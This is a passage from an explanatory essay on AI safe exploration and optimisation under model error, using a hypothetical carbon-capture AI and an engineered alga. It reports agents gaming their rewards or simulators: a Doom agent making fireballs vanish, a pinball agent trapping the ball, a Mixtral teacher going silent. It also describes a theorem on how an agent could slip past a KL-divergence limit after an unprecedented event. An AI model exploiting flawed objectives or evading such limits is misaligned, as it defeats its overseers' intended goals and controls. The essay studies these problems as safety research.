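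Unlike the 2020 agent, this one can have several mentors, and the proof gives a rate of learning. The agent falls noticeably short of the best mentor on roughly T^(2/3) of its first T steps, or about 10,000 in a million if we ignore constants. But under the schedule in the proof, an agent that discounts by 1 per cent a step would still leave about 70 per cent of its decisions to mentors after a million steps, and about 4 per cent after a trillion. The agent is also a variant of AIXI, so it cannot be computed exactly.

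### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), at the University of California, Berkeley, try to avoid the impossible computations by replacing a full set of world-models with a measure of similarity. Their paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, treats each step's payoff as the probability of getting through that step without catastrophe, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of surviving the whole run. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only by asking a mentor what the mentor would do.

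The first result is negative. In the worst case, any agent that asks its mentor for help on a shrinking fraction of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe over a long enough run, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action. An answer in one section gives no information about the others, so an agent that rarely asks must guess in most of them, and the small risks add up.

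Their positive result assumes that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. It also needs an assumption called local generalisation, which says that advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If x and x′ are two situations,

|safety of the mentor's action for x − safety in x of the mentor's action for x′| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

The algorithm is simple. It mostly follows a standard learning method, but before acting it looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor recommended the same action. If even that is too different, it asks. The learning method keeps mistakes rare, and the rule about asking keeps each mistake small. With n numbers describing each situation, the agent's extra chance of catastrophe compared with the mentor shrinks roughly as

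T^(−1/(2n+1))

A longer planned run lowers the total risk because the agent sets a stricter standard of familiarity from the start and asks more questions overall. The improvement is slow. Halving the bound takes a run about eight times as long when n is 1, and about two million times as long when n is 10.

Avoiding catastrophe is not enough to be useful, since an agent could do so by achieving nothing. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues therefore adds an ordinary reward and lets actions change the world permanently. It compares the agent with a mentor that starts from the same place and follows its own path, so an agent that falls into a trap the mentor avoids is charged for every later step. They prove that both the total regret and the number of questions can grow more slowly than the length of the run, at a rate of about

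T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for settings with unlimited possible states, irreversible changes and no resets. Ignoring constants, the algorithm needs about 32,000 questions over a million steps when one number describes a situation, 534,000 when it takes ten numbers and 934,000 when it takes a hundred. Any useful description of a sea would take far more than ten. They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with existing data could reduce the number of questions considerably.

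The measure of similarity is a more serious problem in the case of the alga. Plaut and colleagues compare two patients whose X-rays show spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, they argue, a good description would treat the two spots as dissimilar. But whoever builds the description has to know about the jump. A sea just short of an undiscovered oxygen-starved state looks very much like a healthy one, so the agent would think the situation was familiar and wouldn't ask for help. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that they assume something like a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

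### Learning with no one to ask

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, remove the mentor and let the agent abstain safely. On each step, the agent can do nothing and receive a reward of zero, or commit to an existing policy, which earns at most 1 and could cause an enormous loss. The policy works well in familiar situations, and its reward changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar. When the agent abstains, it doesn't learn what would have happened if it had committed.

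An agent that always commits on its first step can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. One algorithm instead stays within a trusted region around familiar cases and commits there unless the evidence already shows harm. It uses a larger region for longer runs. Its average regret falls towards zero as long as the situations all come from one fixed distribution.

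But if every situation is far from anything familiar, no algorithm can succeed. Suppose that committing either always earns a reward of 1 or always does terrible damage, and that nothing the agent already knows distinguishes the two. An agent that never commits may give up a reward on every step, and one that commits once to find out may do the damage. This is the Heaven or Hell problem with the added option of abstaining. Always abstaining is the sensible choice here, but it means the agent never learns which world it is in.

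A programme that had worked only in ponds could use this method to move gradually to larger ponds and then to lakes. The method would work only if harm grew gradually along the way and doing nothing stayed safe.

### Who could be the mentor?

The mentor could be a surgeon for surgery or a pilot for flying, but no one has comparable experience of releasing an engineered alga into a nearly enclosed sea.

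Ebtekar and Cohen require only that the mentor know one safe action, not that it recognise every dangerous one. A fisherman who knows nothing about engineered algae could be a safe mentor if he always left the sea alone. People often avoid disasters because they never think of the complicated sequence of actions that would cause them. Cohen and colleagues therefore prefer a mentor who demonstrates actions to an overseer who has to veto dangerous ones, although they think a veto is better where the overseer can be trusted to spot the danger.

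However, the performance guarantees are relative to the mentor. An agent that matches the fisherman has only learned to leave the sea alone. A bolder mentor who would release the alga could teach the agent more, but the safety guarantee would allow the agent to release it too. If that mentor had a 30 per cent chance of killing the sea, an agent that did almost as well could have a chance of just over 30 per cent.

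Adding mentors doesn't solve this. The Golden Handcuffs agent learns to compete with the best mentor, but its guarantee rules out only what every mentor would avoid. The agent also sometimes hands control to a mentor chosen at random. If nine mentors are careful ecologists and the tenth is eager to intervene, the guarantee doesn't rule out harm that only the tenth would cause.

Several of these papers also allow the mentor to be a trusted AI system. Someone would first have to establish that it was safe in this field, and its record in ponds would not show that. A mentor trained on the same measurements as the agent might also share the agent's blind spots, in which case its advice would not help.

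In a field that nobody understands, these methods mostly transfer the risk of exploring from the agent to the mentor. That is useful if the mentor can learn safely, for instance by running trials in closed basins for years. If it can't, its first release would be as uninformed as the agent's. Plaut and colleagues advise in their 2024 paper that it may be better to avoid the application if no mentor is almost always safe. But if the sea is already dying, even a fisherman acting as the mentor has no safe action to demonstrate.

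## Does searching harder make errors in a model more dangerous?

An agent that can't safely experiment on the sea can still compare plans in its world-model. The carbon programme could simulate thousands of interventions and carry out only the one that scores best. A longer search finds a better plan if the model is accurate, but if the model is wrong, it also turns up more plans that score well only because of the model's errors.

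### The best-looking option

Suppose ten plans are all worth nothing, and the programme's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the programme picks the plan with the highest estimate, which averages about 1.5. With 100 plans, it overestimates the plan it picks by about 2.5 on average, and with 1,000 by about 3.2. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006.

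The overestimate grows slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a standard result that the highest of N such draws averages at most

√(2 ln N)

which is 3.7 for 1,000 plans and only 5.3 for a million. The same figures describe the benefit of searching. If the plans really differed in value with a standard deviation of 1 and the estimates were perfect, the best of 1,000 would be worth about 3.2 more than the average plan. Whether those 3.2 units are real or illusory depends entirely on the accuracy of the estimates.

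Most cases lie in between. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give results for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. If the values are equal, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of error. If neighbouring values are one standard deviation apart, it falls to 0.54, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. At three standard deviations apart, it is 0.07. Their original article gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because a fault in their simulation understated the disappointment.

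The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is over-optimism about the chosen option, which may still be a good choice. If every estimate is equally noisy and the plans are otherwise alike, the plan that looks best still has the highest expected value. But the over-optimism matters when the agent compares that plan with an option whose value it knows. The programme might give up a sure gain of 1 for a release that it values at 3.2 but that is worth nothing.

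### A correction, and what it needs

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the agent knew beforehand about plans of that kind. If the true values of plans average 0, the correction is

revised value = estimate ÷ (1 + error variance ÷ variance of true values)

Suppose the true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The programme estimates that releasing the alga in the sea is worth 3, but the sea is unfamiliar, and such estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 3. Correcting for this error reduces the estimate to 3 ÷ (1 + 9), or 0.3. The programme estimates that growing the alga in closed tanks is worth 1. Tanks are familiar, so the standard deviation of the error is only 0.3, and the correction reduces the estimate to 1 ÷ 1.09, or about 0.92. A programme that makes this correction therefore chooses the tanks, although its original estimate for the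 sea was three times as high.

Now suppose the programme also uses 0.3 as its error for the sea, and that figure is wrong. The correction works as designed, but with the wrong figure it lowers the estimate from 3 to about 2.75, and the programme releases the alga.

The false figure also makes a test look pointless, just as underestimating the chance of collapse did earlier. A perfect test of the release would be worth about 0.15 units to the careful programme but less than a billionth of a unit to the overconfident one. The test has value to the careful programme because the sea might turn out better than the tanks after all.

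The blogger titotal simulated a similar choice among 30 charitable projects in *The best cause will disappoint you*. Half the projects were as good on average as the rest, but their estimates were four times as noisy. A noisy project had the highest estimate 93 per cent of the time, and choosing it was usually wrong. Ignoring the noisy projects saved nearly twice as many lives as picking the top estimate. With the correction, the simulated donor chose the project with better evidence 90 per cent of the time and made the right choice 75 per cent of the time.

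In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) study this bias at Meta, which uses the same online experiments to choose product changes and to measure their effects. The 2026 version of the paper reports 10,000 simulated experiments in which the correction removed the bias on average, however strict the rule for selecting winners. It did so because the method assumed the correct distribution of true effects, which is known in a simulation. They warn that such methods are sensitive to that assumption, and arguably more so when the data have been selected.

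As titotal notes, nobody sees the true values outside a simulation, so it is hard to separate real differences between projects from errors in judging them. Plans may also share errors. If the programme overestimates every plan for the sea by the same amount, this doesn't affect which sea plan wins, but it does favour the sea over the tanks. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the right correction also depends on whether the aim is to forecast the winner's value or to minimise regret.

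### More plans, worse results

An agent that knows the size of its errors gains from every extra plan it compares, so the optimiser's curse doesn't by itself mean that an agent should search less. Searching harder is dangerous when some errors are larger than the agent thinks.

Suppose one plan in a hundred involves an unfamiliar system and has an error deviation of 3, while the rest have an error deviation of 0.3. One agent knows which plans are unfamiliar and corrects each estimate accordingly. An overconfident agent corrects every estimate as if the deviation were 0.3. The table gives average results for the plan each agent picks, in the units used above.

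| Plans compared | Agent that knows its errors gains | Overconfident agent expects | Overconfident agent gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 7.3 | 0.8 |

With 100 plans, the overconfident agent picks the unfamiliar one about a fifth of the time. With 1,000 it picks an unfamiliar plan nearly four times in five, and with 10,000 almost always. The agent uses the same model in every row, but a harder search is more likely to find the few places where that model is bad.

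An agent can partly protect itself without knowing which plans are unfamiliar. If it knows only that one plan in a hundred is unfamiliar, it should value a plan estimated at 3 at about 2.5, one estimated at 4 at about 1.4, and one estimated at 5 at about 0.5. Accurate estimates almost never reach 5, so an estimate that high is a sign of error. *A normative theory of luck* describes a 2012 model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which exceptional success is also evidence of lower merit. The mechanism is different, because early luck in that model makes later success more likely, but in both cases the most impressive results come from the least reliable settings.

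How suspicious the agent should be depends on the rarest and largest errors, which are the hardest to study. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) discusses optimising a measure that differs from the agent's real goal by some error. In the cases studied so far, strong optimisation remains useful if extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors. If extreme errors are more common, the options that score highest may have almost no real value.

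Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post on LessWrong, disagreed about whether a superintelligence would escape the curse. One hoped the problem would be smaller for it than for people. Another expected it to be just as serious, because the universe will always be more complicated than any model of it. The table suggests that the answer depends on how well the system judges its errors and how many plans it can compare, which needn't improve together. A more capable system will probably have smaller errors and judge them better, but it can also compare far more plans. If it compares a hundred times as many plans without learning which of its estimates are bad, it may do worse than before.

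### Agents that train inside a model

The errors in the table are random, but a learning agent can also find a model's faults by trial and error and learn to rely on them.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a version of the video game Doom. They first trained a neural network on recordings of the game until it could generate a playable imitation. The agent then practised only in the imitation, scoring a point for every time step it survived, up to about 2,100. In early experiments it found ways of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they began to form, but these movements had no such effect in the real game.

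Ha and Schmidhuber explain that an agent trained inside a learned model is drawn to situations far from the training data, where the model is wrong. Their agent could also read the model's internal state, which made the errors easier to find.

Raising a setting called temperature, which made the imitation less predictable, reduced the problem. At a temperature of 0.1, the agent averaged 2,086 in the imitation and 193 in the real game, slightly below the 210 averaged by an agent acting at random. At 1.15, it averaged 918 in the imitation and 1,092 in the real game, well above the 750 needed to count as solving it. At 1.30, the imitation was so erratic that the real score fell to 753.

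*World Models* (2018), the longer version of the paper, attributes the score of 193 to the imitation monsters, which failed to shoot at that temperature whatever the agent did, so the agent never had to learn to dodge. This is a simpler explanation than the common one, that the agent exploited its model. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence that searching does harm, because the agent's own behaviour caused that fault.

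Later cases suggest that the problem also affects larger models. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems finding unexpected solutions, 16 of them newly documented by the researchers involved. Dharna, Lu and colleagues argue that large models trained on internet data still exploit loopholes, and that greater ability can make this worse. The collection can't show how often this happens, because they chose cases that were surprising.

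Hard searching has also worked well. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that was so unusual that players wondered whether its operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game. AlphaGo had the exact rules of Go, so its search couldn't exploit errors in a model of the game, unlike a search through simulated seas, which could exploit errors in the simulation.

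### Pessimism when the data are fixed

Ha and Schmidhuber could test their agent in the real game. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of records, such as past hospital treatments, without trying anything new. The records contain little data on actions that people rarely took, so the agent's estimates for those actions are poor, and if it picks the action with the highest estimate, it tends to pick one of these rare actions. Because it can't try the action, it never discovers the mistake.

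The usual answer is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty:

score = estimate − λ × estimated error

With λ at 1, the release scores 3 − 3 = 0 and the tanks score 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the programme chooses the tanks. An agent that can safely experiment often adds the uncertainty instead of subtracting it, which leads it to try the options it knows least about. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* suggested using both methods, so that while planning, an agent gives the most scrutiny to the options that look best, and when it acts, it penalises whatever uncertainty remains. The programme would then study the sea first and build the tanks unless the study went well.

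*From Curiosity to Caution* applies pessimism to language models. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and a learned scorer picks one. An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why picking the top-scoring answer can go wrong. A model gives a good answer (true quality 0.9) 49 per cent of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49 per cent, and a bad one (0.4) 2 per cent. The scorer rates them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 respectively, putting the bad answer first because it has a feature that the scorer overvalues.

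If the model writes one answer, the average quality is 0.74. If it writes five and the scorer picks the one it rates highest, the average quality of the chosen answer rises to 0.84, mostly because a good answer beats the mediocre ones. But 100 answers usually include at least one bad one, and the average quality of the chosen answer falls to 0.47. The scorer is the same throughout and mostly ranks answers sensibly. A penalty of 0.03 on rare answers would fix the problem in this example, though it would also penalize an answer that was rare because it was brilliant.

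A penalty also needs an estimate of the error. One common method is to train several models on the same data and use the disagreement among their predictions as the estimate. This works where the data are thin and their predictions differ, but if all the models make the same mistake, such as leaving out the toxin-producing bacterium, their predictions agree and the penalty stays small.

### Settling for good enough

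Another approach is to limit the search. Shah and colleagues describe this as a safeguard that could work even when people can't detect bad behaviour during training. It relies on the intuition that an agent has to search harder to find a loophole than to find the intended behaviour.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for such limits. It concludes that a sufficiently capable agent maximising an imperfect objective will cause a catastrophe unless the objective contains an astronomical amount of detail. An agent with suitably limited capabilities can still improve on the present situation. The argument concerns errors in the objective rather than in the world-model, but in the best-of-N example, too, a moderate amount of search gives the best result.

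The oldest design of this kind is the satisficer, which the economist Herbert Simon proposed in 1956. It takes the first option whose estimated value passes a threshold. The threshold is only a lower limit, so it does not rule out extreme plans. If the carbon programme must store at least a million tonnes, filling every sea with the alga and building a few tanks both pass, and the satisficer adopts whichever it happens to consider first.

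Requiring a satisficer to be confident of reaching its target can make extreme plans more likely. Suppose using the tanks has a 90 per cent chance of reaching the target, and filling every sea has a 99.9 per cent chance. If the system must be at least 95 per cent confident, it can't choose the tanks but could still choose to fill every sea.

The optimiser's curse affects satisficers too, because a threshold also selects for plans whose value the agent has overestimated. With the mixture of plans in the table, about 2 per cent of plans with an estimate above 1 are unfamiliar, compared with 46 per cent of those with an estimate above 3. A satisficer with a low threshold is therefore much safer than one with a high threshold, whatever order it searches in.

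### Quantilisers

A quantiliser picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution of actions. Jessica Taylor proposed the design at MIRI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem the design addresses with a system that has to make money on the stock market, whether or not this crashes the market.

The designer starts with a distribution D over actions, such as the actions that competent people take. The agent ranks the actions by its own estimate of their value, keeps the top fraction q, and draws one at random in proportion to D. Because the agent only discards actions and rescales the rest, it takes no action more than 1/q times as often as D does. If harms can't be negative, then

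expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under D

Suppose one in 10,000 of the many carbon projects that marine engineers have proposed would kill a sea. A quantiliser with q set to 0.1 picks at random from the top-ranked tenth of the proposals, so it picks a deadly one at most one time in 1,000, even if all the deadly ones rank in that tenth. An agent that always took the top-ranked proposal could pick a deadly one every time.

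The bound holds without anyone knowing which plans are deadly or why the model rates them highly. The corrections described earlier all need an estimate of the model's error, so the bound has an advantage over them when no one has recognised the model's errors.

A smaller q makes the agent more ambitious. If the estimated values follow a bell curve, the top tenth average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean and the top hundredth about 2.67. Reducing q from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore adds about 0.9 of a standard deviation in estimated value, but allows ten times as much harm. With the mixture of plans in the table, an overconfident quantiliser gains about 1.6 on average when q is 0.1 and 2.2 when q is 0.01. It gains only 0.7 when q is 0.001, because nearly all the remaining plans are unfamiliar. The best of these results, 2.2, is well above the 0.8 that the same agent gets by taking the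 top plan out of 10,000.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee holds if the effects missing from the agent's estimates can be very bad but only moderately good. No other method offers a better guarantee in that case. If the missing effects can also be very good, the quantiliser loses its guarantee and only plain imitation has one. People's usual actions might then be safe on average only because a few have large hidden benefits, and the quantiliser might discard those few.

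Carey also tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks where the agent's score differed from what the designer wanted. In a pinball game, an agent could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers indefinitely. The full optimiser exploited the flawed score in all three tasks, and the quantilisers outperformed it in each. One quantiliser, with q at 0.01, clearly beat simple imitation of human play at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. One of these was pinball, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. Carey notes that the agents learned from limited samples and only approximated a true quantiliser.

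Repeated choices weaken the guarantee. If an agent quantilises each of five successive decisions with q = 0.1, it can make a particular sequence of five actions 100,000 times more likely than it was under D. The designer can avoid this by having the agent quantilise once over complete plans, but then D must be a trusted distribution of complete plans, which is harder to obtain.

For the carbon programme, a trusted distribution is as hard to find as a qualified mentor. If one engineer in ten would suggest a deadly release, a bound of ten times that risk is 100%, which gives no protection. A quantiliser never chooses a plan that no person would propose, which rules out both strange disasters and strange improvements. It is most useful when people already do a task safely and someone wants it done somewhat better.

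### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers of language models use a related method. They first train a model to imitate human text, and then train it further to earn a reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original imitator. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(agent ‖ imitator) = Σ agent's probability × ln(agent's probability ÷ imitator's probability)

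If the imitator would take some action one time in 1,000 and the agent always takes it, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. If the imitator would never take the action, the divergence is infinite, so any finite limit rules the action out. Limiting the divergence therefore seems to stop the agent from doing anything that the humans being imitated wouldn't do.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this reassurance fails when the imitator only predicts what people would do. Suppose an ecologist would never open the release valve, but the imitator is uncertain and assigns that action a probability of one in 200. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the ecologist.

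Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and favours simple ones. In the proof, each hypothesis has a twin that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, such as the first time all the programme's sensors give the same reading, and then predicts that people will do whatever earns the most reward. The same kind of twin protected the pessimistic agent with a mentor, but here it helps the agent escape its limits. If the twin's description is 20 bits longer, it keeps about a millionth of the original's probability until the event.

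The agent can behave normally until the event and then follow the twin. Switching uses about 14 nats of its allowance, and after that it can pursue near-maximal reward indefinitely while using little more of the allowance. More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened become rarer extremely slowly as data is added. This undermines the intuition that bad behaviour takes a lot of searching to find, since a plan for seizing the maximum reward may be quite simple to describe.

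Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a language model from 2023. The agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies were. They limited its total divergence from the original model to either 10 or 20 nats. With a limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because once a conversation has gone silent, the original model also predicts more silence. With a limit of 10, the agent did the same less consistently.

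An automated judge preferred the original model's teacher to the 10-nat agent in 85 per cent of comparisons, and to the 20-nat agent in 89 per cent. A budget of 10 nats lets an agent adopt a behaviour that has a one in 22,000 chance under the original model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores a student in even one in 22,000 of the conversations people collect for training, so the agent had probably moved further from real people than from the model of them.

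The experiment is modest evidence for the theorem. The harm was rudeness, the judge was the fairly weak GPT-3.5, and no agent waited for an unprecedented event. Cohen and colleagues also accept that the silent strategy didn't confirm their claim that the most rewarding strategies are simple for the reason the theory gives. But the result shows that an agent can use a small allowance to switch to a simple pattern and then stay there. Spreading the same allowance over longer conversations didn't make the silences less frequent.

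Their alternative is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. Suppose that in one model the ecologist waits 90 per cent of the time and opens the valve 10 per cent of the time, and in another she always waits. The imitator then waits 90 per cent of the time, never opens the valve, and asks her the remaining 10 per cent of the time. As long as the true model is in the set, an agent is at least as close to the ecologist as it is to the imitator, so an agent with a finite limit on its distance from the imitator would never do something she would never do.

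Nobody knows how to build this imitator at a practical scale. Training several models and comparing them might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend that where mistakes could be catastrophic without a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities. They also expect the design to limit how far a system can surpass people. In theory, the agent asks for help less often over time. But in a sea that no ecologist has managed before, plausible models of what an ecologist would do might differ on almost every action, so the agent would spend most of its first years asking for help.

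## Do more able people and institutions intervene more carefully?

An agent that asks people for help is only as careful as the people it asks. People are also the only well-studied example of agents with high general ability working on complex systems. Critics of the claim that a superintelligence would intervene rashly expect more able agents to be more careful. If that were generally true, psychologists should find that more able people are more careful than less able ones.

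A trend among people may not extend to a superintelligence, because the range of human ability may be narrow next to the gap between people and such a system. People also get tired and frightened, and they can't simulate a plan a thousand times before acting. Frequent carelessness among clever people would show that ability doesn't guarantee care, but a far more capable system might still be careful.

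### Famine in Tanaland

In the 1970s the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner began to study how people make decisions by giving them simulated worlds to run. In one, participants had dictatorial powers over Tanaland, an imaginary African community, and were told to improve its people's well-being. They had six opportunities over ten simulated years to review their policies. According to Terse Systems' blog summary of Dörner's book *The Logic of Failure*, participants introduced artificial fertiliser and better medical care, and residents lived longer and had more children. The first three sessions went well, but famine typically broke out in month 88.

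A toy calculation shows how success can lead to famine. Suppose the food supply starts 30 per cent above what people need and rises each year by 5 per cent of that original need, while the population grows by 7 per cent a year. After three years the surplus is still about 22 per cent of the original need. After seven years it is down to 4 per cent, and in the eighth year it is gone, even though the harvest has grown every year.

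In a larger simulation, 48 students each served as mayor of a small town called Lohhausen. The model had more than 2,000 variables and compressed ten years into ten hours. Dörner and Funke (2017) report in *Complex Problem Solving* that intelligence test scores did not predict who governed well. The successful mayors stayed calm when things became difficult and switched easily between analysing details and looking at the whole. Dörner adds in his book that good and bad mayors proposed about the same number of hypotheses, but the good ones tested theirs. The good mayors also made more decisions, so their care did not mean intervening less.

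Many participants did the opposite under pressure. Dörner and Funke call this the emergency reaction, in which people reflect less on what they are doing, act faster, take more risks and break more rules. They also form broader explanations and test them less. Other common mistakes are responding only to the latest figures, gathering information selectively, and jumping from one problem to the next without settling any, known as "thematic vagabonding". The comparison with machines is weakest here, because an AI system need not react to overload this way.

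### How much intelligence helps

Later research does not support the early finding that intelligence makes no difference. *Complex problem solving and intelligence* (Stadler, Becker and colleagues, 2015) combined 47 studies with 13,740 participants and found an average correlation of 0.43 between intelligence and performance on complex problem-solving tasks. If both follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people would do better about 64 per cent of the time.

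The correlation varies widely around this average, depending on the type of task. *Fluid Ability (Gf) and Complex Problem Solving (CPS)* (Kyllonen, Anguiano Carrasco and Kell, 2017) gives a correlation of 0.59 for sets of very small systems and 0.34 for simulations with many variables, the kind closest to Lohhausen. At 0.34, the more intelligent of two people would do better about 61 per cent of the time.

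Psychologists disagree about which figure matters. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Altmann (2020), in *Problem-Solving and Intelligence*, point out that the correlation for the small systems rises to 0.72 after correcting for unreliable measurement, and they regard problem solving as the essence of intelligence. In *When Less Is Less*, researchers who helped develop both kinds of test doubt that a series of simple systems measures complex problem solving at all, since the evidence for such tests comes mostly from school grades. Dörner and Funke likewise compare solving the small systems used in school surveys to working out how to use a ticket machine.

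The correlation for many variables is more relevant to the alga, since a sea has many interacting parts. It may be somewhat too low, though, because luck affects the score from any single run of a long simulation, and noisy scores weaken a correlation.

Kyllonen and colleagues describe an experiment in which Goode and Beckmann had people control a system of connected variables. Participants with higher reasoning ability controlled it much better when they were told how the variables were connected, but ability made little difference when they had to discover the connections themselves. Goode and Beckmann thought it unlikely that people learned the structure simply by interacting with the system.

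If the same were true of the carbon programme, greater ability would help it most in the parts of the sea that people had already mapped and least with the unrecorded bacterium. This study can't rule out that a superintelligence would be far better than students at designing experiments to find missing connections. But the students had every reason to work out the structure, and their intelligence did not make them do it well.

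### Willingness to take risks and skill in judging them

In lottery experiments, which measure caution more directly than success in a simulation does, more able people avoid risk slightly less than others do. Lilleholt (2019), in *Cognitive ability and risk aversion*, combined 97 studies of gambles in which people could only gain, with 90,723 participants, and found a correlation of −0.07 between ability and risk aversion. With a correlation this weak, the more able of two people would be the less risk-averse about 52 per cent of the time. Results differed greatly between studies, and Lilleholt found no link when the gambles included losses, although only 12 studies used losses alone.

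Even the weak link may come partly from mistakes. Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2018), in *On the Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Risk Preference*, describe an experiment in which Andersson and colleagues gave Danish adults lists of ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. On one list, a risk-neutral person should choose the safer lottery twice and the riskier one eight times. Suppose such a person picks the wrong lottery in one row out of five. The expected number of safe choices is then

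2 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.2 = 3.2

instead of 2, so a careless person looks risk-averse. On the other list, the right answer was six safe choices and four risky ones. The same rate of error gives 5.6 safe choices, and the person now looks slightly fond of risk. The results followed this pattern. Less able people appeared more risk-averse than others on the first list and less risk-averse on the second.

Andersson and colleagues suggest that the link in earlier studies may be spurious. Dohmen and colleagues accept that the design of a list can distort the measurement, but they think ability is still relevant because it affected what people chose. They also note that less able people describe themselves as less willing to take risks, which random error alone would not easily explain.

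Outside the laboratory, Dohmen and colleagues find that able people tend to avoid harmful risks and accept favourable ones. In a study of more than 250,000 Swedish men, those with higher test scores at conscription were less likely to have been convicted of violent crime. Among 158,044 Finnish men, those with higher scores were more likely to own shares, but they also tended to hold less risky portfolios and earned better returns for the risk they took.

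The Finnish figures show why willingness to take risks is different from skill in judging them. An investor who understands shares may buy more of them than a nervous neighbour, yet worry less and lose less money. With greater skill, the carbon programme could likewise release some organisms that a less capable system would keep in the tank, and reject others that the less capable system would release.

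Lottery experiments also leave out most of the difficulty of deciding whether to intervene, because the experimenter states the odds. Lilleholt excluded 11 studies of decisions with unknown odds, and the decision about the alga is of that kind. Someone who is excellent at comparing a one-in-ten chance of a loss with a certain payment can still be poor at noticing that the one-in-ten figure is a guess.

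### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Participants in Tanaland had no expert colleagues, but scientific institutions can have experts check one another's work. American nuclear weapons scientists did this several times when they only partly understood the physics. The best-known episodes show in some detail how a check can succeed or fail, but they can't show how often checks fail, because people remember them for their high stakes or large mistakes.

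At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe did the calculations and judged this virtually impossible. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the meeting, took the question to Arthur Compton, one of the heads of the project.

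The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton had told her he would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Bethe later rejected any such figure and insisted that the physics left no chance.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the reasoning in a 1946 report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. For a range of temperatures, they compared the energy released by fusing nitrogen with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. The loss was always larger, even though they assumed a generous rate of fusion, so a reaction would die out instead of spreading. They still called for further work, because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. By then the United States had exploded its first bomb, in the Trinity test of July 1945, and used two more against Japan.

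The pressure to proceed came first from fear of a German bomb. After Germany surrendered, it came from the war with Japan and from President Truman's meeting with Stalin, which opened the day after the Trinity test. The physicists took the danger seriously and judged it correctly. But the people who checked the calculation were also building the bomb, and because the project was secret, almost no one at risk knew the question had been raised.

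### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examine calculations of this kind in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). An expert who calculates a tiny risk has really calculated the risk on the assumption that the argument is sound. The full probability has a second part:

P(disaster) = P(disaster, if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster, if flawed) × P(flawed)

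Suppose a calculation puts the risk of disaster at three in a million, but there is a one in 100 chance that the calculation is seriously flawed, and a one in 100 chance of disaster if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 100 in a million, more than 30 times the calculated risk. Refining the calculation until it gives three in a billion hardly changes the total.

The flaw may be in the theory, the experts' model of the problem, or the arithmetic. A separate argument for safety that relies on different assumptions reduces the risk from all three, but calculating the first argument's result to more decimal places doesn't help with any of them.

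The same reasoning changes what the carbon programme should do. In the earlier example, a programme that put the chance of a dead sea at 0.5 per cent skipped the basin trial, because the trial was worthwhile only above 1 per cent. Suppose the programme allows a 5 per cent chance that its model is wrong, and a 20 per cent chance of collapse if it is. Its estimate becomes

0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 20% = about 1.5%

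and it should run the trial.
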